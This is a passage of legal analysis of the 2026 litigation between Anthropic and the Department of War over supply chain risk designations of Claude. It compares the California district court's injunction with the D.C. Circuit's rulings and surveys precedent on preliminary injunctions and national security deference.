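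The majority's reading is also hard to limit to Anthropic, because every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The department accepted OpenAI's filters, although they literally deny the user a function. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

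A defender of the majority could answer that a supplier that meets the definition can be excluded only if the secretary also finds the exclusion necessary. But most AI suppliers would still meet the definition, so their protection would depend mainly on how closely judges examine the secretary's findings.

Henderson's approach also has a drawback, because a developer could announce that its model will stop working in the middle of certain operations, and FASCSA would not apply since the developer had disclosed this. The department would have to protect itself in other ways, such as refusing the product or telling its contractors not to use it. Since it can do so, Henderson's reading seems better. In California, the government objected that its ordinary powers might not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this concern and that the procurement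 rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred companies.

### Less intrusive measures

The two courts applied the requirement on less intrusive measures very differently, although its wording is almost identical in both statutes.

Lin was not satisfied with a bare statement that no such measure existed. Nothing in the record showed which alternatives the department had considered. Hegseth was required to explain them to Congress, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss them. Lin inferred that he had never made a reasoned decision on the point.

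The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break". The alternative, it said, was a slow, expensive and uncertain inquiry into every possible use of Claude by each of the department's main contractors. The department would struggle to trace a model through hundreds of suppliers' products, but it had simpler options that stopped short of a complete exclusion. It could have refused new versions that failed its tests, for example, or excluded Claude only from systems where an unexpected refusal would endanger someone. If an agency can reject all partial measures because working out the details would take too long, the requirement will seldom protect a developer whose product is widely used.

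### Notice and a chance to reply

The designation letters of March 4 took effect immediately. Anthropic did not receive the FASCSA determination behind one of them until March 19, ten days after it sued. The department had skipped FASCSA's 30-day reply period by relying on the exception for urgent national security interests.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that any mistake in using the exception was harmless because an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The department had sent Anthropic a supplementary notice and supporting materials along with the determination, the company had responded, and Hegseth had turned down its request for reconsideration on June 3. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim, holding that the need to act quickly allowed the department to hear the company after excluding it.

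A court has some reason not to order a hearing that has already taken place, but an agency could then skip the advance notice, reject the company's later objections and cite that rejection as proof that skipping the notice did no harm. A reply is more useful before an official has taken a public position, and Hegseth had already written "This decision is final" in his February 27 post.

Lin reached the opposite result under the Fifth Amendment. Section 3252 gives a supplier no right to notice, presumably because Congress expected most targets to be hostile foreigners without constitutional rights. But Anthropic is an American company, so the department had to follow the Constitution as well as the statute. The company had a protected interest because the government had damaged its reputation and taken away its right to be considered for federal work. Without a real emergency, officials first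 had to tell Anthropic of the proposed designation, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing.

Lin thought a reply from Anthropic could have mattered. Michael's main fear was that the company would shut Claude down or change it during an operation, and Anthropic could have explained before the decision why it had no way to do so. The remaining worry was about future versions, which Lin did not consider urgent because the department decides when to install them.

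The government could argue that the country had been at war with Iran since February 28 and that the department could not keep building a distrusted supplier's model into its systems. That claim of emergency is less convincing because Michael still thought a deal was close on March 4, and the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. A long phase-out is compatible with an urgent need to stop new installations, but officials could probably have suspended them while giving the supplier a short time to reply.

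Lin relied heavily on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, decided by the D.C. Circuit on August 18. The department had listed Hesai as a "Chinese military company" without giving it a proper chance to respond. The court held that Hesai was entitled to notice before being listed unless the government showed a particular need for speed, and it refused to presume that a response would have made no difference. Five weeks later, a panel of the same court accepted that Anthropic could be heard after the government had acted. FASCSA's express exception for urgent cases may justify treating the companies differently, but that depends on the strength of the department's evidence of urgency.

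The department also broke its own rules under section 3252. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was responsible for research and engineering and was negotiating with the company at the time. Michael said a reorganisation had moved the task to his office, but the department had not changed the regulation. The government argued that its procedural errors were harmless because there was "no doubt about the Secretary’s commitment to his course of action". Lin answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information, and that an agency cannot call such errors harmless when their effect is uncertain.

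### The ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic

Hegseth's February 27 ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic went much further than either designation. Read literally, it barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

Section 3252 does not let the department control what its contractors buy for unrelated work. The government conceded in court that the ban had no statutory basis. It argued that the post was not a final decision a judge could review, and that nobody should assume Hegseth meant to exceed his powers. But he had not withdrawn the ban, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyers had refused to agree to an order against enforcing it.

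Lin called the ban a secondary boycott and held it unlawful. Hegseth had stated the department's position definitively and made it effective immediately. Contractors had good reason to obey even without a formal penalty, because the department could quietly give its next contract to someone else. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration.

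During the case, the Justice Department described a much narrower exclusion. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. It also said that the section 3252 designation did not stop them from using an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, although the Department of War might forbid this by other means. These statements were useful to contractors, but they came only after Anthropic had sued. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not revive the boycott, because FASCSA also concerns what agencies and their contractors buy for government work.

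President Trump's order to the whole government raised a separate problem, because neither designation covered civilian agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids agencies to impose sanctions that the law does not authorise. Lin applied that rule against the Defense Department and eight other agencies that had issued orders to stop using Claude. The agencies had described the orders as routine decisions about office software, but many of their messages cited the president's instruction.

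Anthropic's claim against five more agencies failed because they had taken only provisional steps. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended Claude "until further guidance is received". Lin also rejected the company's claim that the president had no power to give the order, because Anthropic had not shown that the order exceeded his constitutional authority. A developer in the same position would do better to challenge each agency's response to the order than the president's power to give it.

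### The rehearing petition and the other appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition appears to have still been pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, and appeals courts refuse most such petitions. If the court granted the petition, it would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would stay in force while the judges reheard the case. Anthropic could also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

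The company has one more opportunity, outside the courts. FASCSA requires an agency head to review these determinations every year, so the department should reconsider this one by March 2027, though it can leave it unchanged.

In California, Lin's August judgment set aside the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing the wider bans. The government had already appealed her preliminary injunction in April to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, last revised on October 19, listed it as ongoing and mentioned no appeal against the August judgment. The government's ordinary 60-day deadline for filing one was October 26.

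## Preliminary injunctions and stays

Lin's August judgment changed fairly little in practice because she had already blocked the same measures in March, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. In a dispute over military AI, an early order like this may matter more than the final judgment, since the department can finish a deployment long before the case is decided. Chief Justice Roberts (2009) gave a similar reason for early intervention by courts in *Nken v. Holder*. He wrote that if a court takes the time it needs, its decision may come too late to help the party seeking relief.

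### What a plaintiff has to show

In a district court, the fastest option is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within hours or days but which normally lasts no more than two weeks or so. A preliminary injunction lasts longer, and the Supreme Court set out the test for one in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show four things:

- it is likely to win the case;
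- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours it;
- an injunction would be in the public interest.

A company that challenges an agency's decision directly in an appeals court, as FASCSA requires, asks for a stay instead. The test comes from *Nken*, in which a man sought to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation. Judges ask whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will probably win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. According to the Immigration Policy Center, the Court considered the first two questions the most critical.

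When the government is the opposing party, the last two factors, harm to the opposing party and the public interest, merge because the government is supposed to act for the public. This can help the Defense Department a great deal, since a judge who accepts that an order would harm a military programme has also accepted that it would harm the public. But the public also has an interest in officials obeying the law, so a judge who thinks the government has probably broken the law can count that in the plaintiff's favour.

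### The Navy's sonar and the whales

*Winter* was itself a dispute over military technology. The Navy had scheduled 14 training exercises off southern California, running until January 2009. Crews would practise finding submarines with mid-frequency active sonar, which sends loud pulses of sound through the water and picks up the echoes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and others sued to protect whales and dolphins. According to *Supreme Court Says Navy May Continue Sonar Training* (Bowling, 2009), the injuries they attributed to sonar included hearing loss, decompression sickness and strandings. NRDC had some reason to be optimistic, because a judge had granted it a temporary restraining order in 2006 over sonar in another naval exercise (Lightbody, 2019). The two sides settled that case within days of the order.

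The main legal claim was that the Navy should have prepared the detailed impact statement that the National Environmental Policy Act requires before a federal project that may significantly affect the environment. The Navy had prepared only a shorter assessment, which found no significant effect. The justices later disagreed about what that assessment predicted. The majority cited eight serious injuries to dolphins a year, which lookouts could probably prevent, and temporary disturbance to beaked whales. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, cited 564 physical injuries and 170,000 disturbances of the animals' behaviour.

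The district judge in Los Angeles first banned the sonar from the exercises. The Ninth Circuit found that order too broad, so in January 2008 the judge replaced it with six restrictions. The Navy appealed only two. One required crews to switch off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The other required them to reduce its power by six decibels during "surface ducting", a condition in which sound travels unusually far. President George W. Bush exempted the exercises from a coastal protection law, and a White House office approved a substitute for the usual impact statement, but the lower courts kept the restrictions in place.

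In November 2008 the Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions on sonar training that the Navy had challenged. The Court said that irreparable harm must be likely, rejecting the Ninth Circuit's view that a possibility of harm was enough if the plaintiffs had a strong case. The justices added that the lower standard would have led to the same result. As the case note *Winter v. NRDC* (2009) explains, the Navy's need to train outweighed even a near certainty of harm to marine mammals. The Court never decided whether the Navy had broken environmental law.

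The Court relied heavily on sworn statements from senior officers. The Navy was already switching off its sonar when an animal came within 200 yards, and the new distance made the protected area more than a hundred times larger. The lower courts had thought that shutdowns would still be rare, but the officers said that a single shutdown at a critical moment could waste several days of training, because crews need days to build a picture of their surroundings. The lower courts had also pointed out that surface ducting was uncommon, but Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that this was why the Navy needed to train in those conditions whenever it got the chance. He wrote that "military interests do not always trump other considerations", but he did not think this case was close.

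A government lawyer defending a military AI system would cite *Winter* first, and it is a strong precedent. If the Court would not impose a few changes to a training exercise, an order to switch off an AI system during a war would be much harder to justify. The case also suggests that the reporting and testing laws Congress has passed on military AI would rarely support an injunction. The Court stressed that the plaintiffs were ultimately entitled to an impact statement, not to an end to sonar training. Someone who sued over a missing AI assessment would likewise have difficulty getting an order to stop using the system.

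A military AI case would differ from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* in some important ways. According to the opinion, the Navy argued that it had trained with sonar in the same waters for 40 years without one documented injury to a marine mammal. The department could not make a similar claim about a model released last month. A statute that prohibited a use of AI would also give a plaintiff much more than a right to have the government prepare paperwork. And the Supreme Court left in place the four restrictions the Navy had not challenged, including a ban on sonar within 12 miles of the coast, so NRDC did get some protection for the animals, mostly where the Navy found it could train without the sonar.

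### Two orders within two weeks

Anthropic asked Lin for a temporary restraining order on March 9. The next day she decided to treat the request as one for a preliminary injunction, to give the government time to answer and herself a fuller record. The change also helped Anthropic, which first saw Under Secretary Michael's memorandum when the government filed its response on March 17. At the hearing a week later, the government's lawyer admitted knowing of no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude without the department's consent, and said the department was carrying out an audit to find out. Lin granted the injunction two days later in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

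On March 11 Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to stay the FASCSA designation. On April 8 Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao unanimously denied the request. The table compares the two orders.

| Question | Judge Lin, March 26 | D.C. Circuit, April 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which measures were at issue? | The president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the section 3252 designation | The FASCSA designation |
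| Would Anthropic probably win? | Yes, on free speech, fair procedure and the Administrative Procedure Act | The judges did not decide |
| Would it suffer irreparable harm? | Yes, to its constitutional rights, its reputation and its income | Yes, to some degree, and mainly to its income |
| Did the harm to speech count separately? | Yes, even though Anthropic had kept speaking | No, because Anthropic had not shown that the designation was silencing it |
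| What would an order cost the government? | Nothing that it had shown, since the department could still drop Claude | A great deal, since the military would have to prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier in wartime |
| Where did the public interest lie? | In upholding the Constitution and open debate about AI safety | In leaving the military's choice of AI to the department |
| Result | Injunction | No stay, but a faster schedule |

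The D.C. Circuit judges accepted that the exclusion could cost Anthropic significant sums it would never recover from the government. But they described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They decided it was outweighed by the government's interest in avoiding "judicial management" of how the department obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict".

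### Why the results differed

The court decided the case in September on FASCSA's broader definition of a supply chain risk, but the judges set the legal questions aside when they ruled on the request for a stay. The government also suggested that FASCSA's review provition gives the D.C. Circuit no power to grant a stay, and the judges found it unnecessary to decide whether that was right. If it is, a supplier excluded under FASCSA cannot get interim protection from any court, since no other court can review the exclusion. The suggestion looks weak, because under *Nken* granting stays is one of a federal court's traditional powers, and Congress would presumably have said so if it meant to remove that power.

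Putting the legal questions aside affected the balance. Lin thought the government had probably violated the Constitution, which for her weighed heavily in favour of an injunction. She also followed earlier rulings that the government suffers no harm when a court merely ends an unlawful practice. The D.C. Circuit has itself said there is generally no public interest in continuing unlawful agency action. But judges cannot give that point much weight if they have not asked whether the action is lawful.

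Some scholars think this is the right way to handle a stay. *Stays of Injunctive Relief* (2019) argues that a quick look at the merits is unreliable and tempts judges to match their final decision to their first guess. Henderson joined the April order and then dissented in September, which weakens the order's support for the second worry. The article would have judges ask instead whether circumstances could change in a way that would prevent the appeals court from giving meaningful relief. That question would suit military AI well because it focuses judges on deployment lock-in. But a judge who ignored the merits would treat a clear violation of a statute the same as a doubtful one.

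The scope of the measures explains part of the difference. Lin was reviewing a ban covering every federal agency and a boycott that could have reached any company doing business with the military. Customers had already pulled out of three deals worth more than $180 million in total just before closing, and Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. By April 8, Lin's injunction was in force and had stopped the widest measures. The D.C. Circuit judges did not mention it, but it had just prevented the worst injuries to Anthropic. The judges noted that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and they quoted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers would be unaffected. Anthropic's success in California may therefore have weakened its request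 in Washington.

But scope cannot be the whole explanation, because Lin also blocked the section 3252 designation, which affected the department's most sensitive systems much as the FASCSA designation did.

The courts also disagreed about how retaliation harms a speaker. Lin treated the punishment itself as the injury. She required Anthropic to show that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, not that they had silenced Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit looked for evidence that the company had said less during the litigation, found none, and so treated the harm as lost business. Lin's approach fits better with *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), in which the Supreme Court found irreparable harm where public employees faced dismissal for not supporting the party in power. The D.C. Circuit's approach gives less protection to a speaker who continues despite retaliation than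 to one who stops. It also leaves out the effect on other developers, who might withhold their objections after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Lin considered that effect through briefs from AI researchers and trade associations.

The courts' biggest disagreement seems to have been about what an order would make the department do. Lin wrote that her order did not require the department to keep Claude on any national security system, so the risk of sabotage by a hostile supplier did not count against an injunction. The D.C. Circuit thought a stay would force the military to keep using a supplier it did not want, though Anthropic had never asked for that. Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May that the department could decline to buy an unsuitable model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

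The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is stronger for contractors' use of Claude than for the department's own purchases. Without a designation, other companies could have kept building Claude into products for the military until the department changed their contracts one by one, which is hard to do quickly in a war. But the judges did not ask whether a narrower stay could solve this problem, for example by suspending the designation while letting the department keep Claude out of systems used in combat. In the same order, they told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, an important fact the judges were unsure of.

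Because of deference, that uncertainty favoured the government in the D.C. Circuit, which said it does not lightly override the department's judgments on national security. Lin, by contrast, looked for evidence that the measures addressed a specific danger and found none.

### What the injunction left open

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before the president's post. It bars 17 agencies from carrying out the president's directive and bars the department from enforcing Hegseth's ban or the section 3252 designation. But every agency remains free to do anything it could lawfully have done on February 27. The department could still stop using Claude, switch to OpenAI or Google, and insist on "any lawful use" in its next contract.

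For that reason, Lin required Anthropic to post only $100 in security, whereas Amazon had to post $42 million in the JEDI case. The government argued that it might have to spend money on unwanted uses of Claude, but Lin replied that her order did not require the government to buy anything.

The injunction protected Anthropic's business but not the two bans that had started the dispute. The company remained excluded from the department's supply chain because the FASCSA designation was still in force. Hours after Lin's ruling, Michael posted that this designation was "in full force and effect" and outside her jurisdiction. Lawyers were divided about this. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*, had spoken to some who thought only the D.C. Circuit could suspend the FASCSA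 designation. On that view, Anthropic was in much the same practical position as before. Bullock added that Lin's order could also be read as covering both designations.

The broader reading relies on a clause that forbids any other action to "implement, effectuate, or further the purposes of" Hegseth's February 27 directive. That directive ordered a supply chain risk designation without naming a statute, so the FASCSA designation arguably implemented it too. But the injunction names only the section 3252 designation, and Lin's opinion notes that Anthropic was challenging the FASCSA letter separately. Michael was probably right, because a judge who cannot review a FASCSA exclusion should not be able to suspend it through a general clause in an order about something else.

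The April 8 order removed most of the practical doubt, though a law professor writing that day in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* was still trying to work out how the two rulings fitted together. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the department's declaration stood while the wider government ban remained blocked. The Treasury could use Claude again if it wanted to. A defence contractor could use it for a commercial customer but not in its work for the department.

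### Who an injunction protects after *CASA*

Until 2025, a single district judge could sometimes block a federal policy for everyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA*, decided that June, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such "universal" injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given the courts. The case arose from President Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship. Judges may still give complete relief to the people or organisations that sued, even if others also benefit.

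*CASA* was little obstacle for Anthropic. It limits who can benefit from an injunction, not how many agencies a judge can bind, and the challenged measures targeted only Anthropic. If the department had later designated OpenAI, OpenAI would have had to bring its own case.

The ruling matters much more in surveillance cases. Suppose a journalist proves that the department uses an AI model to analyse a database of millions of Americans' location records. The natural remedy is an order to stop analysing the journalist's records, which would let the department continue with everyone else's. If the department could not separate the journalist's data from the rest, the judge might have to halt the whole programme to give the journalist complete relief.

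A similar problem arose with the bulk collection of phone records that the ACLU challenged in New York. In November 2015, Judge Richard Leon in Washington ordered the National Security Agency to stop collecting the records of one lawyer and his firm. The government said that the only practicable way to comply was to shut down the programme immediately. The D.C. Circuit suspended the order, and the programme ended later that month on the date Congress had already set. An agency that builds a system in which nobody can isolate one person's data can thus make a modest injunction look like a threat to national security. Judges should be wary of rewarding that, but they may have no quick way to check an agency's claim that it would have to shut down the whole system.

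Plaintiffs can get wider protection in two ways. One is a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Within two weeks of *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire used one to block the citizenship order again. It would be hard to define the class for a secret programme, and even harder to prove that its members had suffered the same injury.

The other is section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency's action to prevent irreparable injury. Lin used it alongside her injunction to suspend Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. Because such a stay suspends the agency's action itself, it could in principle block a new AI policy for everyone. In *CASA*, the Supreme Court left open whether the Act lets courts set aside agency actions completely. The government argues that relief under the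 Act should also reach only the plaintiffs, so a surveillance plaintiff cannot rely on section 705 to avoid *CASA*.

### Delays for appeal and the Supreme Court

Injunctions often do not take effect immediately. Lin suspended hers for seven days so the government could ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay, and Anthropic did not object. A week made little difference to a company protecting a long-running business relationship, but an analyst could finish many searches in that time.

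A stay can also last much longer. In December 2013 Leon found that the phone records programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment and granted an injunction against it, but he stayed the order pending appeal because of the national security interests at stake. The appeal took twenty months, and the government kept collecting the plaintiffs' records throughout.

The government appealed Lin's injunction on April 2 without asking for an emergency stay. It may have seen little need for one while the FASCSA designation kept Claude out of the department's supply chain. That choice hurt the government in August, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused its request for another seven-day pause because it had complied with the injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm.

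If the appeals court will not suspend an injunction, the government can apply to the Supreme Court. The justices usually decide these emergency applications on short written arguments, without a hearing. They are supposed to use the *Nken* factors, but a writer on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) complains that it is hard to tell how the justices apply them because they rarely give reasons. In May 2025, for instance, the Court let the department enforce its ban on transgender troops during the appeals without explaining why.

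Two other emergency rulings give a better idea of what the justices might do about military AI. One concerned a 2022 order by a Texas judge that stopped the Navy from penalising a group of SEALs and other sailors who refused the COVID-19 vaccine on religious grounds. The Supreme Court suspended the part that kept the Navy from considering vaccination when it decided whom to deploy, but left the sailors' protection from discipline in force. By that logic, the justices would be more likely to leave in place an order protecting a developer from punishment than one telling commanders which model to use.

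The second ruling went against the government. In October 2025 a judge in Chicago temporarily blocked President Trump's deployment of the National Guard in Illinois. The president had relied on a statute that applies when he cannot execute the laws "with the regular forces". In *Trump v. Illinois*, on December 23, the Supreme Court refused to let the deployment go ahead. It thought that "regular forces" probably meant the military, and that the government had not shown any authority to use the military to execute the laws in Illinois. A majority was thus willing to enforce the wording of a statute even at the emergency stage, and against a president who claimed an urgent need for troops. However, the deployment was within the United States, and the state suffered a direct injury to its own powers.

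### If the plaintiff wanted to stop a use

Suppose instead that Congress had passed the imagined ban on profiling Americans from bulk data, the department broke it, and someone who could prove they were in the database asked for a preliminary injunction.

This plaintiff would have less trouble than Anthropic showing that the harm is irreparable. A company can estimate the value of lost contracts, but a later judgment cannot undo what an official learned from a profile. In a case about autonomous weapons, the harm could be someone's death. It would be difficult to show that this plaintiff was likely to suffer the harm, as *Winter* requires, particularly if the department kept its use of the model secret.

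The balance of hardships would be harder for the plaintiff to win. Lin could tell the government that her injunction did not burden it, but an order against profiling would take away a tool analysts were using. The D.C. Circuit's concern about judges managing military technology, which was overstated in Anthropic's case, would apply directly here. The government would submit sworn statements from senior officials, as the Navy did in *Winter*, and the judge might have to read them in private without hearing the plaintiff's response.

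The plaintiff's best reply would be that Congress had already weighed these interests when it passed the ban. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam that would have wiped out the snail darter, a small fish, because the Endangered Species Act left judges no room to decide that the dam was worth more. But the Court allowed more flexibility in *Weinberger v. Romero-Barceló* (1982), where the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the required pollution permit. It held that a judge could order the Navy to apply for a permit and let the training continue in the meantime, because the water pollution law allowed that discretion and a permit would eventually satisfy it. A flat ban on AI profiling would resemble the law in the dam case, while a rule that the department must get approval first would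 resemble the permit requirement.

Where the military used the model would also matter. A judge might well halt the profiling of people in Ohio while the case was pending, especially if the government could not connect it to a current operation. The same judge would be very unlikely to suspend a targeting system in the Gulf, even under an equally clear statute, because soldiers could die if the judge were wrong.

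A careful plaintiff would therefore ask for less than a complete halt. A judge could order the department to preserve its logs, to run no new searches on named people, or to have a senior official approve each search until the case was over. These orders would be easy to obey, and the department might not appeal against them. In *Winter*, the Navy did not appeal against four of the six restrictions. Such orders could limit the damage and preserve the evidence, although an illegal programme could continue in the meantime.

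Suing before the system went into service would help a plaintiff most. Preliminary injunctions are meant to preserve the status quo, and the Ninth Circuit expects a stronger case from a plaintiff who wants to change it. Before deployment, a judge can tell the department to wait while analysts keep using their existing tools. Once thousands of analysts rely on the model, the department can argue that using it is the status quo.

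## How far judges defer on national security

National security deference is the weight judges give to the executive's judgment on defence and security. The Supreme Court lifted the sonar restrictions in *Winter* largely because it trusted the Navy's officers, and the government asks for similar trust in almost every defence case. This deference can decide a suit over military AI even when the plaintiff has standing, has sued in the right court and has a clear injury.

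Judges give more weight to some government claims than to others. For instance, a court may accept the department's prediction of a danger but reject its reading of a statute.

| What the judge has to decide | Example from the Anthropic dispute | Weight the government's view usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous something may become | Could a later version of Claude fail in combat? | A great deal |
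| What has happened, and how urgent it is | Did Anthropic object to a military operation? Was there time for a hearing? | A lot, if some evidence supports it |
| What a statute means | Does "manipulate" cover an open refusal? | Little since 2024, unless Congress left the choice to officials |
| Why officials acted | Did Hegseth want to punish Anthropic's speech? | Judges presume good faith, but evidence can rebut it |

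For forty years, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a rule from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they can still learn from an agency's experience. The Court did not discuss defence agencies, so the government could argue that older cases entitle the executive to more deference on defence. But the Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires judges to decide "all relevant questions of law" and makes no exception for defence.

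Congress can still leave a choice to officials. Under FASCSA, judges decide what counts as a supply chain risk, but they will rarely overrule the secretary's decision on whether an exclusion is "necessary to protect national security". A statutory limit on military AI would work the same way. If Congress banned profiling Americans from bulk data, a judge would decide what "profiling" means, but if it banned only profiling that the secretary considers unnecessary, the secretary would in practice decide what was legal.

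### How the doctrine developed

Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a Navy base that serviced nuclear submarines after the Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not second-guess the refusal. A clearance depends on a prediction of how someone will behave, and the Court thought outsiders were badly placed to say how much risk was acceptable.

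Government lawyers now cite *Egan* in disputes that have nothing to do with clearances. But the Court wrote in *Egan* that judges hold back in military affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and a statutory limit that people could enforce in court would meet that condition. *Egan* also did not settle what happens when officials violate the Constitution. Four months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court held that a CIA employee dismissed after he said he was gay could bring constitutional claims, even though the director had almost complete discretion over dismissals.

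Judges defer most to the government on security clearances, but even a clearance decision can be overturned if the reason for it was unconstitutional. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* describes how Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, lost his clearance. Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore it after finding that officials had retaliated against Zaid for his work.

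In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American groups wanted to teach two organisations on the government's terrorist list to settle disputes peacefully. A federal law made this a crime. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, accepting the view of Congress and the State Department that even peaceful help could free up resources for violence and make the organisations look legitimate. The Court did not require hard proof, because the government was trying to prevent future harm. But it interpreted the First Amendment for itself and wrote that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". Lin quoted that passage in Anthropic's favour. The government's support from the case was also limited because Congress and the executive had agreed in *Holder*, whereas Anthropic argued that Hegseth had acted without authorisation from Congress.

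*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) is the government's most helpful precedent on motive. President Trump had restricted entry from several countries, most of them majority-Muslim, after promising during his campaign to keep Muslims out. The Supreme Court upheld the order 5–4. It was willing to consider the president's statements, but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to national security. Several agencies had reviewed vetting procedures around the world before the president signed the order, which made the security explanation easier to accept.

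As Just Security points out, the test came from immigration law. The order kept out foreigners with no constitutional right to enter, and the political branches have unusually broad power over admission. Applying the test to a San Francisco company that says the government punished it for speaking would extend it considerably.

### When the executive had to explain itself

A year after the travel ban case, the Supreme Court was much less trusting in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The commerce secretary wanted to add a citizenship question to the census and said it would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had decided to add the question first and looked for a reason afterwards. The Court held that the explanation appeared contrived, and that judges need not show "a naivete from which ordinary citizens are free". The administration soon dropped the question.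 But the case did not involve national security, and the Court did not say whether it would examine a defence secretary's motives as closely.

Companies that the government calls a security risk have had some success with procedural claims. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects in Oregon close to a Navy training area, and in 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not question the president's view of the danger, which the statute put beyond review. Judge Henderson, the dissenter in Anthropic's case, wrote the opinion.

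In January 2021 the Defense Department listed the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department's evidence included a Chinese government award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's plans to invest in 5G networks and AI. In March, Judge Rudolph Contreras in Washington granted a preliminary injunction. He noted that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award and that many consumer electronics companies invest in 5G and AI. He also doubted that serious security interests were at stake, since the department had hardly used its listing power for almost twenty years. Two months later, the department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

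In May 2021 Contreras also granted an injunction to Luokung, a Chinese mapping technology company. The department had relied on Luokung's business with Chinese state bodies. Contreras held that the law required effective control or common ownership, and that ordinary dealings with the state did not amount to either. These two cases show that a judge can enforce a statutory definition against the department even when the plaintiff is a company from a rival power. They are limited evidence, though, because both were early rulings by one judge and neither company was supplying software to American forces.

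Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, had less success under a newer listing law with broader definitions. A district judge upheld its listing in July 2025. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai on notice, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the appeals court found only procedural errors and sent the matter back without cancelling the listing. A company can therefore win on procedural grounds and remain listed while the department prepares a better explanation.

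### How often the government wins

Statistics on these cases are scarce, and no study covers military AI. *The Continuum of Deference* (William Eskridge and Lauren Baer, 2008) examined 1,014 Supreme Court cases from 1984 to 2006 in which an agency had interpreted a statute. The agency won 68 percent of them, including all of the cases in which the justices applied the special deference reserved for foreign affairs and national security. But there were only about nine such cases, and justices may have mentioned deference mainly when they already agreed with the government. *Loper Bright* has since changed the law.

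Guantánamo cases show more clearly how much deference on facts can matter. From 2008, prisoners there could ask federal judges in Washington to examine the evidence for holding them. Mark Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall Law School found in *No Hearing Habeas* (2012) that prisoners won 59 percent of the first 34 cases. In July 2010 the D.C. Circuit overturned one of those wins in *Al-Adahi v. Obama*, criticising the trial judge for considering each piece of evidence in isolation. Prisoners lost 11 of the next 12 cases.

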